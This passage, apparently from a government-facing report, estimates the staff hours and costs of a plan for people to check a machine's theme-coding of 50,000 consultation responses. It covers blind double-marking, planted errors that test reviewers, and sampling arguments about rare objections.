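| Two people write their own themes before seeing the machine's list | 300 responses each, all different | 160 minutes per 100 | 16 |
| They compare their themes with the machine's and agree on a list | One meeting | 3 hours each | 6 |
| Two people mark the same responses without seeing the machine's ticks | 500 responses, each marked twice | 1 minute per marking | 17 |
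| A third person settles their differences | 250 responses | 1 minute | 4 |
| Reviewers decide on themes where the models split, then see the machine's mark and may change their answer | 5,000 responses | 30 seconds | 42 |
| Other staff prepare planted errors, and reviewers answer them | 200 errors | 5 hours' preparation, then 30 seconds each | 7 |
| Officials decide whether possible rare objections need an answer | 300 machine-flagged points | 5 minutes | 25 |
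| **Total** | | | **117** |

The first time in the table comes from CAT's users. The one-minute marking time is slightly more than Schroeder's unaided workers needed for longer passages, and the remaining times and quantities are guesses that a pilot could replace. At about £267 a day, the government's valuation of this kind of work, the plan's 117 hours would cost a little over £4,000. Editing the machine's ticks on all 50,000 responses, at 19 seconds each, would take about 264 hours, so the plan would still be quicker if it took twice as long as estimated. With 17 questions, as in the DWP consultation, the plan would need about 2,000 hours.

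The 600 responses in the first step are enough to give a 95% chance of seeing all 15 themes at least once, even if each appears in only 1% of responses. The 500 blind markings estimate, to within about four percentage points, how often the machine and a person choose identical themes. They also show how often two people do so on the same responses. They are less informative about individual themes, since a theme in 5% of responses would appear only about 25 times. If the machine misses a third of the cases of an important theme, the department should reword that theme, run the mapping again and mark a fresh sample, which would take another 21 hours.

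The department plans to have reviewers check up to 5,000 split votes, but the models may disagree more often than that. If they do, the department should start with the themes that could change its decision. Reviewers answer both before and after seeing the machine's mark, so the department can count how often a planted error makes them abandon a correct answer.

The plan is weakest when only one person raises a point. If the models don't flag the pharmacist's response and don't disagree about any of its themes, the chance that either random sample includes it is 1,100 in 50,000, or 2.2%. A person reading every response once, at four words a second, would need about 139 hours.
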